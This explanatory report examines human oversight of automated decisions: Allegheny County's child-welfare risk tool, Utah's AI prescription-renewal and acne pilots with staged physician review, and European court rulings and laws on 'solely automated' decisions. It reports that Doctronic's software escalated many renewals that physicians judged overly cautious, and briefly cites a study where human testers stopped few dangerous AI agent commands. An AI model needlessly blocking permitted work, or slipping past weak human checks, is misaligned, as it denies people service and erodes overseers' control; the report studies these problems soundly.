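The county has since stopped predicting repeat reports and added a default for low-risk families alongside the one for high-risk families. Its Department of Human Services describes the newer rules in a research review (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The tool shows a high-risk notice instead of a number for families scoring 18 to 20 with a child under 16. It shows a low-risk notice for families scoring 12 or less with no child under seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Staff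 make more than 80 screening decisions a day.

### Wrong scores on real cases

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model with facts about families. Some queries returned zero when the true value was higher. For a family with three earlier reports and a parent who had been in jail, the model might receive zeros for both and produce a score of 12 instead of 18, while the screener could still see the correct records in the county's system.

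In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it.

Staff took the scores into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

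Staff followed the mandatory label less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed it, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken labels was wider than nine points.

The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports displaying a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about equally often regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high misled staff more. Except among the highest scores, staff investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families with the same displayed score who were scored correctly.

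Researchers could not ethically run an experiment that showed screeners false scores about real children. The fault let them see how experienced staff handled such scores in real cases, when nobody was testing them. If the screeners had relied only on the score, they would have investigated underrated families at the same rate as correctly rated families with the same displayed score. The rates differed, so the screeners must have used something else they knew.

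But the errors weren't random. The fault often replaced a recorded fact with a zero, so many of the underrated families probably had longer histories than others with the same displayed score. Screeners who simply read those histories would have investigated more of these families without suspecting that the score was wrong. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the model should have produced, though that score may also have been a poor guide to the child's safety. The study therefore shows that staff could make up for missing data, but not that they could recognise a mistaken prediction based on complete data.

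### Racial gaps in the scores and in the decisions

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. In their first analysis, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap under the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used in their *Extended Analysis*. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts of children with the mandatory label.

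| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Workers' decisions differed less by race than the tool's would have at either threshold. The 17.9-point figure probably exaggerates the contrast, though, because following the tool at a threshold of 15 would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions.

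The researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why workers disagreed with the tool. Staff said the score didn't properly reflect the current allegation. In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the screener wanted one because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. In another, a family with a long record of using public services scored 20, but the screener saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody.

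Nine of the 13 said the tool overrated families with many public records and underrated those with few. The county's data includes a family's use of public services but not its visits to a private therapist. A summary of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who disregarded a parent's prison term from ten years earlier. Black families have more contact with public agencies on average, so discounting old records could narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. Five screeners said they did allow for racial bias in who gets reported.

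These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about it.

### Outcomes seen only for investigated families

Decisions with a smaller racial gap aren't necessarily more accurate, because the risks to children may differ between groups. Cheng and colleagues also compared accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues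 concluded that neither could be called more accurate.

Better data would not fully settle the question, because each family gets only one decision. Suppose the tool gives a family a score of 16 and a supervisor decides not to investigate. To grade the tool, researchers would need to know what an investigation would have found, but they know only what happened without one. Because nobody from the county visited, the child was less likely to enter foster care, so the tool's recommendation may look mistaken even if the child was being neglected. Banks likewise never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

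The decision can also affect the outcome that researchers use to grade it. One screener pointed out that only county staff can remove children, so the county's involvement with a family raises the chance of removal. This complicates a promising result from the faulty-score study. Among the families it investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened cases for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and 15% of the others. Screeners therefore seem to have found families who needed help, but the figures can't show how many such families they turned away.

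Workers also said they weren't trying to predict foster care. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was on drugs and whether the child was in danger now. A second report might concern something different, or come from a former partner seeking revenge. The study could therefore count a worker's good decision about immediate safety as an error.

Hospital records partly avoid the problem, because a hospital can treat an injured child whether or not the county investigated. In a field experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, researchers randomly varied whether workers could see a similar tool's score, and found fewer hospital stays for child injuries when workers could see it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the score also reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. But Black children were only 4% of those involved with Larimer's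 system, compared with about half of reports in Allegheny.

### Newer evidence on the default

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after it introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. They estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, and that it narrowed the 9.2-point gap among the highest-risk reports by 6.0 points, or 65%. The county's 2024 review gives this last reduction as 83%, based on an earlier version of the study.

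Most of the effect was among reports that normally triggered the high-risk default. The results suggest that screeners had been passing over some high-risk white families, and that the default led the county to investigate more of them. Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to judging the tool in practice by this comparison, but the comparison is still relevant to what full automation might do. The two findings are compatible because the scores can differ more by race than workers' decisions do, while a default based on those scores still corrects some of the workers' inconsistency.

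The size of the improvement is less certain. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then rose part of the way back, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, which start in 2015 and count children instead of reports, show almost no change. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool and still work with the county. A separate evaluation by Stanford researchers, summarised in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), found that the gap in investigations narrowed by 32%, but the result was not statistically significant. Other policies changed over the same period, and the evaluators attribute a fall in cases opened mainly to those changes.

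*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions rather than their recollections. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on past records and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. Allegheny's screeners had said similar things five years earlier, though neither group's explanations show that its disagreements were correct.

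The county still uses the tool, which Allegheny County DHS describes on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page as supporting professional judgement without replacing it. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using a similar tool, and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about racial disparities.

### What helped staff disagree with the score

Staff heard or read the allegation themselves and could open the same records the model used, so a fault in the model's data didn't also affect their information. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result. They add that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced in August 2016, and that people hired later may rely on it more.

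They also had time to examine each report. A screener and a supervisor both reviewed it, they discussed difficult cases with colleagues, and the supervisor could send someone to check on the family before deciding. The testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands had no comparable process. But none of the child welfare studies varied the time available, so they can't show how much it mattered or how little would be enough.

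Supervisors could disagree with the tool. They declined to investigate 21% of children with the mandatory label in Cheng's data and 34% of the reports that displayed it in De-Arteaga's, which covered a shorter period. But disagreeing took extra work, and Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that some screeners were reluctant to do it or felt pressure to follow the tool. The 2026 findings on race also show that making disagreement harder can sometimes help if people's own decisions have been inconsistent.

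Screeners had limited chance to learn from their decisions or improve the tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they did not normally find out what happened to the families. The screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt that the county discounted their feedback on the tool, although the county says suggestions from frontline staff have helped shape its policies. Screeners also didn't know which facts went into a score, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing those facts might have revealed the database fault sooner. But it might also have led screeners to trust the displayed facts and stop checking the original records, making them more vulnerable to the same fault.

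## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: review that loosens in stages

In Allegheny County, a supervisor makes the final decision on every report, however well the risk tool has performed. In Utah's prescribing pilots, physicians check all of an AI system's decisions at first, then fewer as evidence of its safety builds up. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and offers video visits with doctors, was the first company to take part. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system take part in decisions to renew prescriptions.

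### What the agreement allows

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic, which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, runs for 12 months and covers 192 drugs, including contraceptives, vitamins and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic's software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

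A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
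4. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The system automatically escalates a case if the information conflicts, such as when Surescripts shows a different dose, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the case is more complex than a preset threshold, which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician. But if the software can't match the patient to the label, the patient gets a technical support address, and no physician judges whether the refusal was right.

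The signed text reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 250 patients | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | next 1,000 patients | every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse the escalated cases every quarter. An automated grader checks all conversations throughout the pilot. Every prescription carries a physician's name, even if no physician has read it, and the state has agreed not to discipline physicians solely for being named.

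### What the 250 counts

Press accounts disagree about these phases. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gave the same number, with a random sample of about 10% as the next step. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* placed the 10% sample in phase two.

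Under the signed agreement, the 250 patients are counted across all 192 drugs, an average of about 1.3 per drug, so the software could have left phase one without being tested on many of them. The state later tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The January reports match the current rule, but the office doesn't date the change, so they may have described Doctronic's plans rather than the contract.

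The agreement requires physicians to review every phase-two renewal after the software has issued it, so the 10% version is wrong. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirmed this in April and placed random sampling in phase three. The office's list of contract changes doesn't alter this or explain how to count the 1,000 patients if the groups advance at different times.

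The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these classes are the groups, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions, far more than before. But one patient can account for several of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than one renewal each for three patients, because a gap in that patient's history affects all three renewals.

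The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure before it advances, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing score. The office now says it normally requires a numeric agreement rate for clinical pilots. Without a required rate, a company could reach the required number of cases with a mediocre record, and only the office's judgement would stop it from advancing.

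### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

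| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The software and physicians therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. Kappa is about 0.61 if "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription. When the pilot launched in January, a state spokesperson told Axios that the software's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably comes from a Doctronic study, cited in the agreement, in which the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug for a chronic condition, so the 99.2% match was weak evidence of how the pilot would go.

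The 91% is also an uncertain measure of safety. The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic and were checking a recommendation the software had already made, which can lead to automation bias. They also relied on information the software had gathered, whereas Allegheny's screeners could compensate for faulty scores because they could see the family's records and the allegation. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney disease and Surescripts doesn't show it, the software and the physician can both approve an unsafe renewal, and the case counts as agreement. Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has begun an independent review.

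Some disagreements also matter more than others. A missing blood test is more serious for a patient on a blood thinner than for one taking vitamin D, so Doctronic had to analyse each disagreement and rate its risk with a published medical framework. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page updated about three months into the pilot, lists the ratings as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the disagreements that physicians noticed, but errors that both the software and the physician missed never received a rating.

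### How a second review turned 91% into 97%

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the second physician must have accepted about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals, and neither physician accepted the other 22.

This procedure can only raise the agreement figure, because nobody rechecks the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted. If two reviewers decided by tossing coins, the first would accept 50% of renewals, and a second review of the rejected half would raise the total to 75%. A more balanced check would also send the second physician some accepted cases. If that physician rejected 5% of them, the same rate across all 655 would change about 33 renewals from accepted to rejected, and the final figure would be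 about 92%.

The second review is still useful, because one physician's request for a blood test may only reflect that physician's caution. But the second physicians accepted two-thirds of the disputed renewals, while the first physicians accepted 91% of all renewals, so many of the disputed cases were probably harder than average. The 22 that neither physician accepted are the best place to look for missing questions or escalation rules.

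The grades could also make the software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. The office had been more patient in its May data sheet, which TechTarget quotes as saying that caution is welcome in a new system and "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. An unnecessary escalation usually takes some of the patient's time and requires a video appointment, while an unsafe renewal can cause serious harm. Any change that removes the 87 needless escalations could also remove some of the 193 justified ones, so Doctronic would need to test it on both.

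### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 independent cases and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a 95% upper bound, the highest error rate p that would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors in n cases:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
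|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The actual error rate may be far below the bound, but a clean record of this length can't rule out rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 cases and a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000. It would take about 30,000 clean cases to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

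The upper bound on the error rate is higher for individual drugs. The agreement's class for preventing blood clots contains five drugs: apixaban, aspirin, clopidogrel, rivaroxaban and ticagrelor. If 250 prescriptions were divided evenly among them, finding no serious errors in the 50 for each drug would leave an upper bound of 5.8% per drug. Reviewers' mistakes raise the bound further. If physicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the 1.2% bound for all 250 prescriptions would double to 2.4%.

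An absence of reported injuries in phase one is even weaker evidence of how safe the software is on its own, because a physician had to approve each renewal before the patient could get the drug. The better evidence from this phase is how often physicians stopped a renewal that would have caused serious harm. Some harm, such as a slow decline in kidney function, also takes months to appear, so a physician who reviews the file on the first day can't see it.

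Sampling in phase three will be slow to find rare errors. If the software handled 5,000 renewals a month and five of them contained serious errors, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a 5% sample about 77% of the time. The pilot would depend on pharmacists, patients' complaints and the automated grader to find most of the errors.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

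On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The request came in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, who had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this check could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

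The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that outside clinicians had examined the proposal before launch, that Doctronic had to report monthly, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

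The state's reply is convincing about phase one but weaker on the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. In those phases, patients will get drugs before any physician has looked at the renewal. The state relies on good results from the earlier phases to justify this, but those results can't rule out rare errors. The state did promise to share the data with the board, and the two have since formed a working group. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, backed the call for suspension in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

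In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the pilot with how renewals usually work. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill from their own records without asking the prescriber. The board may therefore have described how renewals should work more than how they do. But the office concedes that a local pharmacist talks to the patient and may know their history, and that a full medical record is most useful in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

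### Turning objections into conditions

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had also objected to particular drugs. The memorandum turns these objections into conditions specific enough for software to follow:

| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask set questions before each refill; give 30 days' supply at first; require a physician visit at about day 90, then a physician review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file |
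| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

For the clot-preventing drugs, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, black stools, coughing up blood and cuts that keep bleeding. It would also ask about signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These questions turn a doctor's general worry about bleeding into a checklist, much as a Sydney pathologist's correction became a rule.

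The memorandum's checklist doesn't require these questions for ticagrelor, even though that drug also prevents clots and is on Doctronic's list. A physician worried about bleeding would probably ask them anyway, but software that follows the wording literally would not.

In the memorandum, the office also rejected a strict requirement that Doctronic obtain patients' full medical records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that the software encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline. It also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum requires laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. This weakens the case for leaving records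 optional for patients who take those drugs.

The contract changes listed in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as it stood in October 2026, include only part of this. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative in a headache remedy, which the memorandum had not mentioned. The listed changes omit the bleeding questions, the new visit schedules and the recommendation on medical records. The memorandum had said the drug safeguards should become part of the agreement, so their absence suggests that the state had not made them binding by then. Doctronic may still have built some of them into its software. The original agreement limits how many refills a patient can get without seeing a clinician, but it doesn't set the dates in the new visit schedules.

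The memorandum also asked Doctronic to remove a clause denying malpractice liability from its terms of service. The office now says its contracts prohibit participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that vendors may make major changes to a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

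### Nolla Health and new prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah applied the same approach to a harder decision. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) covered the announcement by Nolla Health, whose system can diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription. Doctronic's software, by contrast, starts from a prescription that a clinician has already written. Nolla's system can choose only from a set list of topical treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year.

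The three stages of review are shorter than Doctronic's, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

An error-free record for 100 patients leaves an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and one for 500 leaves 0.6%. These limits are looser than Doctronic's, even though this system has to make a diagnosis. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, the looser limits make sense when the harm is irritated skin, but they would be hard to defend for a blood thinner. They give less protection against a wrong diagnosis, which may do harm mainly by delaying treatment for another condition. A reviewer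 can catch a wrong diagnosis only if the system has collected enough information to show that the patient may not have acne.

Nolla's pilot began in the first stage, with a physician approving each prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October that some patients were already receiving prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The Doctronic pilot's original term ran until October 2026, and the office has to decide separately on any extension.

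## Courts on human review that exists only on paper

In the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, a prescription can carry the name of a physician who has never read it, and Utah agreed to this openly. In the European Union, one of the main legal limits on automated decisions applies only if no person took a real part in the decision, so an organisation may be tempted to claim that a person decided when software did.

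That limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so a European applicant who fell $3.64 short could rely on the article. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never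 invokes it.

An organisation could try to avoid all this by having an employee sign each decision. European regulators' guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. But they leave open how much a person must do, and two courts considered versions of that question in 2023.

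### SCHUFA: a credit score that settles the loan

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

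The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's top court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. **There is a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
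2. **It rests solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that software produced the score.
3. **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identifies the first condition as the difficult one and notes that the court relied on the German judges' account of how lenders behave.

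The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't do so because it generally lacks the information. The ruling closed that gap but did not make SCHUFA's scoring illegal outright. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorises the practice.

This test depends on outcomes rather than job descriptions, so a bank clerk's signature on each refusal would not change the result if the score practically settles the matter. But the test sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in a fifth of cases might or might not meet it.

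### Uber: two reviewers who had to agree

The Amsterdam case depended on the role of Uber's human reviewers. Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, telling them that they had committed fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, says that software flagged possible fraud and Uber deactivated a driver only after two employees of its risk team agreed. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber told the court that this specialised team had investigated thoroughly. The first court accepted that people had made the decisions.

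In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding. It asked whether the reviews had any real influence on the result, and found that they were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, 2023). The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked from Kraków and that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber over the closures. Uber had called the closures final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

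Requiring two reviewers to agree adds little if both read the same summary from the same software and neither hears from the driver. The two Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about the same written procedure, so a company can't count on a description of its process to prove that anyone followed it.

The drivers won the information they had asked for. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, notes that the court did not let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

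The dispute over "solely" matters to drivers partly because their right to an explanation may depend on it. Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR's right to useful information covers all automated decisions or only those under Article 22. On the narrower reading, a company that adds a nominal reviewer would also escape the duty to explain.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".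 Uber has appealed and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, denies that it ever automated permanent removals. Because the Dutch regulator found no human review at all, the fine does little to clarify how much review would have been enough.

### What the AI Act and UK law require

Under the GDPR, the argument is usually about what a person did in a decision already made. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the system. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

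- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the required oversight varies with the risk. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because reviewers could remember every word of a training slide about over-reliance and still approve whatever the machine suggests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of automation bias among the requirements that traditional compliance tests can't easily address.

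For systems that identify people remotely, such as from a camera in a public place, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each verifier would wrongly accept a false match 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it only 4% of the time. If the second verifier follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. Even two people who never speak may make the same mistake when the software shows them the same misleading pair of photos. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

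Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses (Annex III), such as credit scoring and managing workers | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

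A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never come under Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against the organisation, much as in the SCHUFA ruling, but as one factor among several. The Act doesn't define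 "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. It lets organisations make automated decisions more freely than the EU does, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

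If Green is right, an oversight rule gives the public a false sense of security. It also helps an agency adopt a flawed system, because the agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When harm occurs, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the system goes into use. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor has raised related doubts in a report that lists common but flawed assumptions about oversight, covered in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

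Defenders of a duty to review reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. Someone who loses a job or a loan needs a person to appeal to, and a court needs someone who must answer for the decision. The legal scholars Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert (2023) treat human involvement as necessary to keep organisations from abdicating responsibility.

The Uber case supports both sides. A nominal review persuaded the first court, which is the danger Green describes, but the drivers could challenge that review only because the law required a real one. The evidence on people's abilities is also mixed. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped few dangerous commands, while Allegheny's staff made up for many faulty scores.

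Distinguishing review before a decision from an appeal afterwards narrows the disagreement. A reviewer who approves hundreds of flagged accounts has little reason to doubt any one of them, whereas a driver who appeals brings a specific objection and perhaps new facts. The right to appeal is therefore worth keeping even where routine approval catches almost no errors. But it protects only people who know about the decision and have time to fight it, so it can't replace Green's demand for evidence beforehand.

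### What a log would need to contain

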